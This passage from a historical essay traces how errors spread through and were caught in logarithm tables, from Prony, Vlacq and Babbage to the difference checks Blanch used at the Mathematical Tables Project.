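Nobody knows how much of this the correctors did. The printer, Firmin Didot, had set 527 pages in type by the end of 1795, but stopped as inflation eroded his payments. Peaucelle suspects the money problems were also a convenient excuse, because Prony did not yet have correct figures to print. The tables stayed in manuscript, so most never reached the stage at which Prony wanted a full comparison.

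The way Prony organised the work also helps explain how three or more computers could send him the same wrong number, as Lardner reported. A third person may have repeated the calculation when the first two disagreed. All three would have started from the second group's figures, including any errors in them.

Lardner gives no example, so we cannot tell whether this is what happened. He also does not say how he knew about it, only that he had "reason to know".

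### Edward Sang's accusation

In 1875 Edward Sang, a Scottish mathematician who calculated large tables of his own with his daughters, argued that Prony's runs were far too long, because a computer only found out at the end whether his work was right. Sang was convinced that the computers had therefore exchanged their sheets and corrected them from one another. He complained of a "laxity of discipline" that greatly reduced the value of the tables.

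A computer certainly had reason to look at a colleague's sheet for the same run. If his last value missed the pivot, he might have to redo a day's work, and he could use the sheet to find his mistake quickly. But Sang had never seen the manuscripts. He also wanted support for his own tables and complained that the unpublished French ones were an obstacle.

Roegel considers the accusation exaggerated, although he accepts that it may be true in isolated cases, possibly including the error at 0.00243. He doubts that computers who were proud of their positions would have risked them by cheating, or that the second group would have failed to notice. He also argues that the sets agree so well that there must have been a good system of checking. This last argument is unconvincing, because exchanging sheets would produce the same agreement, as it did with Keech and Robbins.

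There is some evidence that discipline was poor. Peaucelle found that employees increasingly asked colleagues to collect their wages, which suggests that they were absent even on payday. This does not show that they copied when they were at work.

The corrections are better evidence against widespread copying. The manuscripts are full of overwritten digits and pasted strips, and the Institut's set has more than the Observatory's. These repairs suggest that the original sheets often differed, whereas copied sheets would have matched, and that comparing them exposed many mistakes.

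The second manuscript was mostly useful before the sheets were reconciled, so someone who has only the finished manuscripts gains little from it, whether the computers secretly exchanged sheets or the comparers openly made them match. Prony's staff could have preserved more of its value by keeping the original drafts, or at least a list of the disagreements and how they settled them. The drafts would have been bulky and full of crossings-out, and Roegel thinks binding them would have been impossible.

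### How accurate the tables were

Despite all this, the tables were very accurate. Prony wanted the logarithms to be correct to within half a unit in the twelfth decimal, and Roegel found that they almost always are. Lefort, who used the tables to correct older ones, warned that the twelfth decimal could occasionally be wrong by nearly one unit. Even with such errors, Prony's tables were far more accurate than the seven-decimal tables in ordinary use.

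A logarithm that is accurate to 12 decimals can still round to the wrong tenth decimal. The true logarithm of 26,188 is 4.41810233224996, to 14 decimals, and the manuscript at the Observatory has 4.41810233225014. To ten decimals, the first rounds to 4.4181023322 and the second to 4.4181023323. Sang listed seven cases of this kind.

It is hard to say how much of the accuracy came from calculating everything twice. Much of it probably came from the pivots, which gave each run a fresh start and tested its last value by a different method. By Peaucelle's dates, the first set took nine months, but recalculating and correcting took two and a half years with twice as many people.

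Peaucelle thinks that there was a much cheaper way to find mistakes in the additions. The last value of a run can be calculated directly from the figures at its first pivot:

last value = first value + 200 × first difference + 19,900 × second difference + 1,313,400 × third difference + …

If the result does not agree with the last line of the sheet, there is a mistake in the additions. If they agree but both differ from the next pivot, one of the starting figures is probably wrong. A few multiplications could therefore have replaced about a thousand repeated additions for many sheets. But the comparer would still have needed a second sheet or a difference check to find a digit miscopied in the middle of a page.

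## Six errors shared by many logarithm tables

Prony's tables stayed in manuscript, so people who needed logarithms kept using printed tables. People usually tested a printed table by comparing it with another, and according to Lardner, most assumed that if two tables agreed on a figure, it must be right. In an 1827 paper, Charles Babbage showed that this test could fail badly.

The national survey of Ireland needed very accurate logarithms, and a comparison of existing tables found six errors shared by several apparently separate tables. A wider search found the same six errors in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822. Six sets from the Continent also had them, two from Paris and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. So did a two-volume table owned by the Royal Society and printed in Chinese characters, whose makers acknowledged no earlier source.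 Only Georg Vega's tables and the more recent printings of Callet's were free of them.

The earliest table with the six errors was Adriaan Vlacq's, published in Gouda in 1628. Sang's *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874) explains that the English mathematician Henry Briggs had already calculated the logarithms of the numbers up to 20,000 and from 90,000 to 100,000, to 14 decimals. Vlacq calculated the logarithms of the 70,000 numbers between to 12 decimals and printed the whole table to ten.

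### Two loose pieces of type

Two of the six errors are in neighbouring entries and came from a single accident. Lardner reports that the logarithms of 57,628 and 57,629 end in 35875 and 10436 in Vlacq's table. They should end in 35475 and 10836. The 8 and the 4, printed one directly above the other, have changed places. Lardner thought that the inking balls had pulled out both pieces of type and that the pressman had put each back in the other's place.

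Most later tables gave only seven decimals, so their makers cut off the last three figures, including the misplaced digit. The error survived because they rounded first:

| Number | Correct to ten decimals | Vlacq | Correct to seven decimals | Shortened from Vlacq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,628 | 4.7606335475 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335 | 4.7606336 |
| 57,629 | 4.7606410836 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606411 | 4.7606410 |

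In the first entry, the three digits to be dropped are 475, which is less than half of 1,000, so the seventh decimal should stay at 5. With 875 in their place, it rounds up to 6. In the second entry, a digit that should round up from 0 to 1 stays at 0. Lardner counted at least sixteen seven-decimal tables with this mistake.

Shortening the table to seven decimals also made the error harder to find. The steps between the entries from 57,627 to 57,630 should be 75,362, 75,361 and 75,360 in units of the tenth decimal. In Vlacq's table they are 75,762, 74,561 and 75,760, and anyone who subtracted neighbouring entries would have noticed. In the seven-decimal tables the steps are 76, 74 and 76 instead of 75, 76 and 75. The 74 still shows that there is an error, since correct rounding can only produce 75 or 76 here, but a tired reader could easily miss it.

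These errors did little harm, which Lardner does not mention. The correctly rounded seven-decimal logarithm of 57,628 is off by 0.475 of a unit in the last place, and the wrong one is off by 0.525. The error in the entry for 57,629 is larger, but it changes the user's result by only about one part in five million. Swade traces Lardner's emphasis on errors to the lectures his article grew from. Institutes in northern English cities had objected that Babbage's engines were too scientific for a popular audience.

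So the six errors are poor evidence that logarithm tables endangered anyone, but much better evidence of copying, because anyone can recalculate the logarithms and see which tables have the wrong figures. The evidence of copying also doesn't depend on people who wanted the engine built. Edward Sang, who according to Roegel did not support Babbage's efforts to build a mechanical computer, later found more errors that had spread in the same way.

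### Tracing copies by their mistakes

Tables that agree on a correct logarithm may have been copied or calculated separately, since both methods give the same figure. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying. Suppose two tables of 100,000 ten-decimal logarithms are produced separately, and each has 100 entries with one wrong digit, scattered at random. An entry that is wrong in the first table has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being wrong in the second. If both are wrong, the chance that they have the same wrong digit in the same decimal place is 1 in 90. The expected number of identical errors is therefore about 0.001, and six of them would be almost impossible without copying.

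This calculation assumes that mistakes are random. People who work separately can make the same natural slip, as three did with χ Cephei, so a shared arithmetic error is weaker evidence of copying than a shared printing error. Nobody calculating the logarithm of 57,628 would have a reason to swap one of its digits with a digit from the line below.

Because the twenty tables had a common source, they count as only one calculation, and their agreement is very little evidence that Vlacq's figures were right. A majority vote on the logarithm of 57,628 would have chosen the wrong figure by twenty tables to two. The tables may have been useful evidence of what Vlacq printed, but their users wanted to know the correct logarithms.

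Table-makers were not always open about where their figures came from. In 1658 the Englishman John Newton published an eight-decimal table in which he wrote scornfully of "Vlaq the Dutchman" and described a way of calculating logarithms. Sang compared the two men's tables and found that Newton had copied Vlacq's misprints, though Sang remarks that an innocent reader might think Newton had used the method he described.

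Even experts could be wrong about which earlier tables a table was based on. Roegel mentions that the astronomer George Airy described a French table by Jean-Charles de Borda, which Airy had not seen, as an abridgement of Prony's. Borda had in fact relied on Briggs and Vlacq. Anyone who believed Airy and used Borda's logarithms to check a table based on Vlacq's would have thought the check much stronger than it was.

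Vega's table shows that a table can also be free of the known errors without being independent. Vega published a long list of corrections to Vlacq in 1794, and people generally understood that he had at least added up Vlacq's differences to find misprints. To test this, Sang compared Vlacq's logarithms for the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000 with new ones he had calculated to 15 decimals, and listed 42 errors in Vlacq's. Two were misprints, and the other 40 were wrong only in the last decimal. Vega had corrected one of the misprints and copied the other 41 errors.

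Checking this part of Vlacq's table against Vega's would have exposed one of the 42 errors. Sang's comparison exposed all 42 because he had calculated his logarithms from scratch. He estimated that the whole stretch Vlacq had filled in contained nearly 300 errors.

Vega could have found six of the errors without new calculation. They were in entries for numbers ending in zero, such as 22,200. The logarithm of 22,200 has the same decimals as that of 2,220, which appears earlier in the same table. The earlier entry correctly ends in 29745, but the later one ends in 29744, and Vega reprinted the wrong ending.

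Corrections spread less reliably than the original figures. In one extreme case, the first 86 pages of the *Opus Palatinum*, a trigonometric table published in 1596, were wrong. The mathematician Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated those pages and published them in 1607, but most copies already had owners by then, and few owners replaced the faulty pages. Well over a century later, according to Lardner, the table-maker Schulze worked from an uncorrected copy in the library of the Berlin Academy and reprinted all the errors.

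### The same wrong number in two separate calculations

People who calculate independently can get the same wrong answer if they use the same faulty table. In 1822 Babbage wrote an open letter to Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, seeking support for his calculating engine. He described a friend's copy of the French tables of the Sun and Moon, in which the friend had corrected more than five hundred errors. When he and his friend leafed through it, they noticed another error on the fourth page they opened. Babbage thought such errors especially dangerous because "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors."

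Swade points out that this letter is the most promotional of the five papers Babbage wrote about the engine that year, and that the other four are mainly about its uses in mathematics. Babbage therefore had a motive to make the tables look bad. But his argument doesn't depend on how many errors there were, because one wrong entry is enough if both computers look it up.

Giving two human computers different books of tables may not stop them from making the same error. *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, a letter of 1872, traced a wrong last figure in the logarithm of 52,943 to another misprint in Vlacq, who had 85868 where the last five figures should be 85468. The correct seven-decimal value is 4.7238085, but tables shortened from Vlacq, including Taylor's of 1792, Callet's of 1795 and Hutton's of 1804, had 4.7238086. An employer who gave one computer Taylor and the other Hutton would still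 have received the same error twice.

The mistake had survived for almost two and a half centuries. A reader in Milwaukee found it after Sang offered a free copy of his new table to anyone who pointed out an error in it. Sang had calculated logarithms only for numbers above 100,000, so this figure in his table came from Vlacq.

### How Babbage checked his own table

Babbage relied on comparison with other tables for his own published table of logarithms, rather than calculating it afresh. He knew those tables were related, but he compared them with unusual thoroughness. Lardner describes the procedure in detail.

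Babbage began with a copy of Callet's seven-decimal table and used Vega's ten decimals to test whether Callet had rounded each last figure correctly. His readers then checked the proofs of the new table, number by number, in three rounds:

| Stage | Tables used for comparison |
|---|---|
| First proofs | the corrected Callet, Hutton, Vega |
| Corrected proofs | Vega, Callet, and Briggs for the first 20,000 numbers |
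| Proofs from the metal plates | Vega as far as 47,500, Gardiner, Taylor, then Taylor again with different readers |

The readings just before the printer cast the plates found the 32 errors mentioned earlier, and the readings afterwards found eight more. Unless casting the plates or making the last corrections introduced new mistakes, every earlier reading had missed those eight, which were a fifth of the forty errors found. The share missed would be higher if some errors were never found.

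These comparisons worked even though many of the tables descended from Vlacq, because Babbage's printer could make new mistakes that had nothing to do with Vlacq. If a compositor set a 3 instead of an 8, the older tables would all still have the 8. A copied table is as good as a separately calculated one for catching a new misprint, provided that the original figure was right. Repeating the comparison with Taylor made sense for a similar reason. New readers could notice a misprint that the first readers had overlooked, although they could not discover that Taylor was wrong.

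Comparing more related tables exposes an inherited error only if somebody has corrected it in one of them. Vega's table was useful for this because it had none of the six errors, and Lardner confirms that Babbage's table avoided the transposed 4 and 8. But Babbage, who had exposed the six shared errors, passed on another, the wrong logarithm of 52,943, which Sang found in the 1841 printing of Babbage's table.

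Babbage's procedure offered few chances to catch the error at 52,943. The tables of Callet, Hutton and Taylor had the same wrong figure, at least in the editions Sang names. Babbage used Briggs only for numbers up to 20,000, and the last comparison with Vega stopped at 47,500. The earlier comparisons with Vega and the one with Gardiner did cover 52,943. Sang does not list either table among those with the error, so either they had it too or Babbage's readers missed the disagreement.

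Prony's manuscript could have given Babbage a source outside the family. Roegel thinks he probably consulted it at the Paris Observatory to compare it with his own table. The wrong figure in Babbage's 1841 printing suggests that he compared only part of the table or missed this entry.

### When the correction was wrong

Even an independently calculated table can mislead someone who trusts it too much. Pierre Lefort, who had analysed Prony's tables in detail, also used them to correct Vlacq's. This was sensible, because Prony's staff had calculated their logarithms afresh and to 14 decimals, more than Vlacq's.

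One of the entries Lefort changed was the logarithm of 26,188. Vlacq had 4.4181023322, and Lefort concluded from the French value that the last figure should be 3. Sang's longer calculation showed that Vlacq was right. The tenth decimal goes up if the next four figures are 5000 or more. In the correct value they are 4996, but the French manuscript has 5014, an error of 18 units in the fourteenth decimal, or less than a fifth of a unit in the twelfth.

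Vlacq was probably lucky to round this logarithm correctly. To 12 decimals, its correct value is 4.418102332250, so the two figures he had to drop should have been 50, and with only 12 decimals he could not tell whether to round up or down. Small errors in his working, which made him round many other logarithms wrongly, may have led him to the right figure here.

Lefort could have recognised the doubtful cases in advance. For example, if a 14-decimal value may be wrong by up to 50 units in its last place, it does not determine the tenth decimal when the last four figures lie between 4950 and 5050. About one entry in a hundred falls in this range, or some 700 of the 70,000 that Vlacq filled in. Most of the French values are more accurate than that, so the number of wrong corrections would be much smaller. Still, a careful corrector would have marked such entries as uncertain and calculated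 them to more decimals before changing them.

The dispute became public in the 1870s, when Sang announced his list of errors in Vlacq and an article in *Nature* objected that Lefort had already found most of them. Roegel notes that Sang had read only one of Lefort's articles. Lefort's comparison had evidently worked well in most cases, and the logarithm of 26,188 was an exception. In his *Reply to M. Lefort's Observations* (1875), Sang praised Lefort's fairness in presenting even the evidence that hurt Lefort's own case.

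The two tables in this example disagreed only because the true value lay very close to the point where rounding changes direction, and neither contained a blunder. Someone comparing tables who assumes that every disagreement means a mistake, and that the more elaborate source must be right, can replace a correct figure with a wrong one. If a later table-maker copies the wrong figure, it becomes another inherited error.

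### Different methods

Lardner preferred that separate computers use different methods. This makes sense for natural slips, and also for inherited errors, because a second method may avoid the faulty entry that everyone has been looking up.

Sang's proof that the logarithm of 52,943 was wrong is a simple example. The number equals 4,813 × 11, so its logarithm is the sum of two others. To ten decimals,

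log 4,813 = 3.6824158617 and log 11 = 1.0413926852,

which add up to 4.7238085469. The last figure is one too high because both logarithms were rounded up, but the sum is close enough to rule out Vlacq's 4.7238085868. Any owner of Vlacq's book could have done this with one addition, provided that the entries for 4,813 and 11 were right. Comparing a dozen later tables entry by entry would have taken far more work and might only have confirmed the misprint.

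Sang built this kind of check into his own tables. He connected each prime with two different sets of other primes, so he in effect calculated its logarithm twice by different routes.

In his letter to Davy, Babbage had suggested a simpler check for his engine. The user would compare the last number on a page with a value calculated beforehand and, if the two disagreed, have the engine calculate the page again. This would correct errors caused by a temporary fault in the machinery. But if someone had set the wrong starting numbers, the engine would produce the same wrong page again.

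By 1837 Babbage was designing the Analytical Engine, a much more general machine that would take its instructions from punched cards. It was never built. In a manuscript from that year, *On the Mathematical Powers of the Calculating Engine*, he proposed arranging a complicated formula in two or more quite different ways and preparing a separate set of cards for each. The engine would run every set with the same constants. Babbage thought that if the results agreed, the user could be confident they were correct.

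The manuscript also discusses rearranging formulas to save time, and one of its examples can illustrate the check. The sixth power of a sum can be written out in full as

a⁶ + 6a⁵b + 15a⁴b² + 20a³b³ + 15a²b⁴ + 6ab⁵ + b⁶,

which by Babbage's count takes 35 multiplications and six additions, leaving aside the numerical coefficients. Written as (a + b)⁶, it takes five multiplications and one addition. With a = 2 and b = 3, both versions give 15,625. If someone preparing the cards for the long version puts 5 instead of the first 6, it gives 15,529, and the disagreement reveals the mistake.

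The short version has no such coefficient, so that mistake can't occur in it. But both versions need a and b. Suppose b should have been 4, but someone took the value 3 from a faulty table. The correct answer is 46,656, but both sets of cards still produce 15,625. To catch that error, the user would have to get b from a second source and make sure that its author had not copied the first.

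## The Mathematical Tables Project: difference checks and layered tests

A difference check tests the entries of a table against their neighbours, so it needs no second worker or book. Gertrude Blanch relied on it at the Mathematical Tables Project, which employed hundreds of human computers in New York from 1938. She had found that calculating every number twice, or even three times, did not catch enough mistakes.

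### From a misplaced digit to its correction

Take a table of the cubes from 1 to 729 in which somebody has written 152 instead of 125. Three rounds of subtraction give these differences:

| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Entries | 1, 8, 27, 64, 152, 216, 343, 512, 729 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 88, 64, 127, 169, 217 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 51, −24, 63, 42, 48 |
| Third differences | 6, 33, −75, 87, −21, 6 |

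In a correct table of cubes, the third differences are all 6. Here the middle four differ from 6 by 27, −81, 81 and −27, which are 27 times 1, −3, 3 and −1. Each third difference equals the last of four neighbouring entries, minus three times the third, plus three times the second, minus the first. The wrong entry takes each of these positions in turn, from last to first, so its error is multiplied by 1, −3, 3 and −1.

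The four disturbed differences have only one entry in common, 152, so that is the one to correct. The pattern also shows that the entry is 27 too large, so the correct value is 152 − 27 = 125.

An error e in one entry changes n + 1 of the nth differences, by e times the binomial coefficients with alternating signs. The multipliers are 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 for fourth differences and 1, −6, 15, −20, 15, −6, 1 for sixth differences. Each further subtraction makes the error stand out more. Two errors close together produce overlapping patterns, which are harder to separate.

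The differences of most functions never become exactly constant, but if the entries are close enough together, they shrink with each subtraction until little is left except the effects of rounding. In Miller's example, with 1.27857 entered for the logarithm of 19, three neighbouring fifth differences were −180, 182 and −89 in units of the fifth decimal. Ignoring signs, the error in the entry is multiplied by 10, 10 and 5 in those differences. Dividing the sum of their sizes, 451, by the sum of the multipliers, 25, gives about 18, which is the amount missing from the entry. Using several differences instead of one averages out some of the rounding.

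The method also works for an outsider who has only the printed book. In *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1953), S. A. Joffe listed dozens of wrong digits in a 1949 Soviet table, all found by inspecting the figures and checking their differences.

### The limit set by rounding

A correctly rounded entry can be off by up to half a unit in its last place. In the worst case, these errors alternate between ½ and −½ down the column. The first subtraction turns them into errors of 1 unit and each later subtraction doubles them, so nth differences can be off by 2^(n−1) units even if no one made a mistake.

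A real mistake can hide behind this rounding. Suppose an entry is e units too large, which adds 6e to the fourth difference level with it. Rounding in the four neighbouring entries can cancel up to 5 units of that. Since rounding alone can produce 8 units, the comparer can be certain of seeing the mistake only if 6e − 5 is more than 8, so e has to be more than about 2.17. In *Checking by Differences—I*, Miller gives the corresponding limits for higher differences, along with the working limits that Leslie Comrie had arrived at by examining many tables:

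| Order of difference | Largest multiplier of an error | Most that rounding alone can produce | Largest single error that could escape | Comrie's working limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 6 | 8 | 2.17 | 6 |
| 6th | 20 | 32 | 2.70 | 22 |
| 8th | 70 | 128 | 3.16 | 80 |
| 10th | 252 | 512 | 3.56 | 300 |

The worst case is so rare that Comrie could set lower limits, which rounding alone exceeds only about once in a hundred differences. An error of 2 units adds 40 to a sixth difference, which is usually enough to push it past Comrie's limit of 22, but an error of 1 unit is usually too small to do so.

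With the lower limits, about 1% of good differences need a second look. The maker of the table can do this quickly because the worksheets have extra decimals that show how each entry was rounded. Someone with only the printed table may have to recalculate. *Mathematical Tables-Errata* (1952) describes a correction of this kind to a statistical table. The corrector worked mainly by differencing, and used other tables and recalculation where the differences were inconclusive. Some last digits were still rounded the wrong way afterward, though probably none was off by more than one unit.

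A table-maker can largely avoid the problem by taking differences before dropping the extra decimals. If the worksheets have two more decimals than the printed table, an error of one unit in the last printed decimal is an error of 100 units on the worksheet, which is too large for ordinary rounding to hide.

Doing these subtractions by hand is slow and can introduce new mistakes. Taking ten rounds of differences for 1,000 entries requires nearly 10,000 subtractions. Comrie, a New Zealand astronomer, ran the Nautical Almanac Office from 1930 to 1936 and then founded the Scientific Computing Service, where Miller worked. According to Columbia University's *L.J. Comrie*, he discovered that the makers of the National accounting machine, designed for businesses, had accidentally built a Babbage difference engine. It had six registers, enough for an entry and five orders of differences. *Scientific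 Computing in Great Britain* (1946) counted fifteen of these machines in British research establishments, several times as many as American researchers had, although the machine was American. Blanch also took up mechanical differencing, and in 1948 she contributed a paper on differencing with an accounting machine to an IBM forum.

The operator still had to enter the figures on the machine. Miller warned that entering a correct figure wrongly produces the same pattern as a wrong figure on the sheet, so a comparer who trusted the pattern without checking the sheet could change a correct figure to a wrong one.

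### Wrong tables with smooth differences

Suppose the instruction sheet for the cubes has n³ + n instead of n³. The table then begins 2, 10, 30, 68, 130, and every entry is wrong, but the third differences are all still 6. Taking differences once removes a constant error, taking them twice removes a linear error, and taking them three times removes a quadratic error.

Adding up the entries exposes this mistake. The first nine cubes should add up to (9 × 10 / 2)² = 2,025. The sum and the differences have different weaknesses:

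| Fault in the table of cubes | Third differences | Sum of the nine entries |
|---|---|---|
| 125 miswritten as 152 | 6, 33, −75, 87, −21, 6 | 2,052 |
| Every entry calculated as n³ + n | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2,070 |
| 125 and 216 exchanged | 6, 97, −358, 552, −358, 97 | 2,025 |

The differences immediately reveal the exchange, which the sum misses. In the first case, the sum shows that an entry is 27 too large, but not which one.

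Checking sums also takes much less work than comparing one table with another. *Recent Mathematical Tables* (1945) describes a table of powers whose makers added the entries in blocks of 50 and compared each total with one calculated from a formula. They also compared their figures with older tables, including some lent by the New York project. They found errors in several of the older tables but none in the project's.

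Sometimes a comparer can find a smooth error by taking differences in another direction. In 1953 G. W. Spenceley reported that the whole column for an angle of 18° was wrong in a 1947 book of elliptic functions that Spenceley had co-written. The correction ran to 91 lines. The cause is unclear, but one wrong constant used throughout the column could have produced figures that ran smoothly down the page. Differences taken across the page, between this column and those for 17° and 19°, would then have shown a break.

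The error in the *Opus Palatinum*, which faded out over 86 pages, arose because Georg Joachim Rheticus, who began the work, had not calculated the sines to enough digits (Roegel, 2011, *A reconstruction of the tables of Pitiscus' Thesaurus mathematicus (1613)*). The cotangent of a very small angle is almost exactly 1 divided by its sine. To ten decimals, the sine of 10 seconds of arc is 0.0000484814, which has only six significant figures. Dividing 1 by this gives 20,626.467, which is the figure the *Opus Palatinum* has for the first cotangent, instead of the correct 20,626.481. The sine grows with the angle, so the missing digits matter less and less.

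An error that shrank smoothly would barely disturb the differences. These errors were probably more irregular, because some sines round up and others round down. If the second cotangent also came from a ten-decimal sine, it was about 0.004 too large, while the first was about 0.014 too small.

Even so, a difference check would have been useless for the first few entries, because cotangents change so quickly there. The first three are about 20,626, 10,313 and 6,875, and after six rounds of subtraction the first difference is still about 2,947, far too large to reveal an error of 0.014. By the sixtieth entry, the true sixth differences have fallen to about 0.000004, while errors from ten-decimal sines would typically add about 0.0001. A patient comparer could have noticed the errors there and worked back towards the start of the table.

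Adriaan van Roomen, who discovered the error, instead used a relation between entries in different places, a kind of test that programmers now apply to software. One form of the test checks that the cotangent of an angle equals the cotangent of twice the angle plus 1 divided by the sine of twice the angle. For an angle of 10 seconds, the left side was 20,626.467. If the entries for 20 seconds came from ten-decimal sines, the right side was about 20,626.488. Both values are wrong, but the test still reveals the error because they differ.

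Pitiscus worked out the sines to twenty decimals for his corrected pages. He checked some of his multiplications by casting out nines, which means comparing the remainders that numbers leave when divided by 9. He printed the check digits among his results without explanation, and Roegel reports that two later mathematicians could not work out what they were. This check is quick, but it would have missed the 152 in the table of cubes, because swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so 125 and 152 leave the same remainder.

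### A computing office for the unemployed

The Mathematical Tables Project was part of the Works Progress Administration, a US government agency that created jobs during the Depression. Its director, Arnold Lowan, had trained as a physicist. Blanch, who planned the calculations, had a doctorate in mathematics but had been keeping books for a hat shop. By 1940 the project had 450 staff and was the largest computing organisation in the world, according to NIST, the US standards institute whose predecessor sponsored the work.

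The Mathematical Tables Project was meant to employ as many people as possible, so most of its workers calculated by hand, even though desk calculators were common. Few knew much arithmetic. In *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (2001), the historian David Alan Grier writes that a few of the workers were mentally disabled and that some thwarted the calculations. Blanch therefore needed checks that did not depend on the workers' skill or goodwill.

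NIST's *Prehistory* describes how she and her planning committee divided the work. Most workers only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. The workers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall gave the rules that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had one of each was to hand the sheet to Group 2.

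This arrangement prevented some mistakes instead of catching them later. A worker who only adds numbers of the same colour cannot lose a minus sign, which is the easy mistake to make in the star catalogue example.

One group calculated and another checked, according to NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*. The worksheets also let people check their own work before a supervisor saw it, as The New Inquiry's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* reports. Grier compares Blanch's methods to accounting, where a bookkeeper adds the same figures in two ways and expects the totals to match. Difference tables allow a similar test, because the first differences of a column must add up to its last entry minus its first. In the faulty table of cubes they add up to 728, which is 729 − 1, so the subtractions are right even though the 152 is wrong. A mistake in subtraction would probably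 have changed the total.

Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, a short popular article for the Mathematical Association of America, explains why Blanch did not rely on repetition. She learned what people in applied mathematics had long known, that different people who use the same technique on the same calculation are likely to make the same mistakes. The article gives no examples from the project, but it agrees with what Baily found when he recalculated χ Cephei. The risk of shared mistakes was probably greater in an office where everyone followed the same detailed worksheets.

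The few adding machines, all second-hand, went to the project's leaders, who used them to calculate starting values and verify results. This gave the checkers some protection against slips in hand arithmetic, but not against a wrong formula.

### The natural logarithms of 1941

The project's table of natural logarithms shows how several checks can work together. A natural logarithm, written ln, has base 2.71828… instead of 10. The first two volumes gave natural logarithms to 16 decimal places for the whole numbers up to 99,999, and the other two covered the numbers up to 10 in steps of 0.0001. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes how the staff made and tested the volumes.

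They started from a table by Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, first published in 1778. It gave the logarithms of the first 2,200 whole numbers, and of the primes and some other numbers up to 10,009, to 48 decimals. The staff found other logarithms by adding those of the factors. For larger primes they used almost the same formula as Prony's computers. For the prime 10,037, the neighbours are 10,036 = 2 × 2 × 13 × 193 and 10,038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239, and the correction to the average of their logarithms is

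1 / (2 × 10,037² − 1) = 0.00000000496…

The next term of the series would not affect the twentieth decimal, so the staff could leave it out.

The project computed the logarithms to 20 decimals and applied difference tests before rounding to 16. Around 10,000, the sixth differences of the true logarithms are only about a hundredth of a unit in the twentieth decimal, so almost all of what appears in the computed sixth differences is rounding error. By Miller's figures, a full check of these differences would reveal any isolated error of three units or more. Roegel expects that there were occasional one-unit errors, which would hardly matter. Even if every worksheet value were off by one unit, only about ten entries in 100,000 would round to the wrong sixteenth decimal.

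Difference tests could also catch errors inherited from Wolfram. His logarithm of 829 was wrong. If the staff had used it to calculate other entries, it could have spoiled as many as 119 of them, one for each further multiple of 829 below 100,000. These entries are 829 lines apart, so each error would have produced its own break in the differences, whereas a source error that affects a whole stretch of a table smoothly is easy to miss.

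The staff compared the first 20 decimals of Wolfram's logarithms with their own values and listed thirteen that were wrong. Roegel thinks most or all of these were misprints. Six of the thirteen are logarithms of composite numbers, such as 1,937 = 13 × 149, so a reader of Wolfram's table could have found these errors by adding the logarithms of the factors, as with Vlacq's logarithm of 52,943.

After rounding the values to 16 decimals, the staff ran difference tests again. These tests could catch a digit that someone had miscopied while preparing the rounded figures, but they could not reliably catch a last digit rounded the wrong way, because it would be off by only one.

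The last two volumes came from the first two by subtraction. For example, 0.2805 is 2,805 divided by 10,000, so

ln 0.2805 = ln 2,805 − 4 ln 10 = 7.93916 − 9.21034 = −1.27118.

To test these subtractions, the staff added the 20-place values in groups of ten. The sum for ten whole numbers and the sum for the corresponding ten decimals had to differ by exactly 40 ln 10. A slip in one subtraction would have broken this equality, even if it was too small to show in the differences. But an error in ln 2,805 itself would have entered both sums and cancelled out.

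Finally, they compared their values with the *Logarithmetica Britannica*, a separately made table of base-10 logarithms by A. J. Thompson. They added its entries in groups of ten and multiplied each sum by ln 10 to convert it to a sum of natural logarithms. With about 8,000 comparisons, they tested some 80,000 logarithms, covering the numbers from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 30,000 to 100,000, and found no error in either table. A wrong logarithm could have gone undetected only if another error in the same group cancelled it or Thompson's table had a matching error.

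Agreement with Thompson's tables is much stronger evidence than agreement between the tables descended from Vlacq, because Thompson's did not come from the project's worksheets or from Wolfram. Comparing the project's tables with Thompson's could also expose a smooth error that would have passed the difference tests.

Thompson had not yet published the logarithms of the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000, so the project had only its other checks for those. With a little more work, it could have used Thompson's table for them too. Doubling these numbers gives the even numbers from 40,000 to 60,000, which the table did cover, and subtracting ln 2 from the logarithms of the doubled numbers gives the missing logarithms.

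One rather unlikely fault could have passed all these tests. If all of Wolfram's logarithms, including ln 10, had been too large by the same tiny proportion, the differences would still have been smooth and the logarithms of factors would have added up. The comparison with Thompson would also have shown agreement, because the staff would have multiplied his figures by the same faulty ln 10.

Wolfram calculated some natural logarithms by multiplying base-10 logarithms by ln 10, so an error in ln 10 could have affected many entries. But he also used series. For example, 23,401 is 7 × 3,343, and 23,400 has no prime factor larger than 13. A short series gives the logarithm of 23,401/23,400, from which he could find ln 3,343 if he knew the logarithms of the small primes. With 48 decimals, even a very small error in ln 10 should have made his methods disagree.

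### Errors in the printed volumes

According to the NSA history, few errors, if any, turned up in the project's publications. This is a little too generous, but the known errors are minor, and most are of kinds that the worksheet tests could not have caught.

In *Mathematical Tables-Errata* (1946), the project itself corrected three figures in a table published in a journal in 1944. The table related to Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves and vibrations. One entry had two digits exchanged, reading 0.015278693 instead of 0.015278963. A difference check on the final figures should have easily found this error of 270 units in the last place, so it may have arisen in copying or typesetting after the checks. The second mistake was a single wrong digit in a column of second differences, printed to help readers estimate values between the entries. The third was a final digit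 of 3 that should have been 4, an error too small for a difference check on the printed figures to find reliably.

The same list shows how common such small errors could be in other tables. Charles Smiley of Brown University recalculated 1,223 star altitudes in a 1940 US Navy navigation table. He found that 451 were wrong by at least one unit in the last place, and 42 of those by two or more. The largest errors were 0.4 of a minute of arc, which would have shifted a navigator's position line by less than half a nautical mile.

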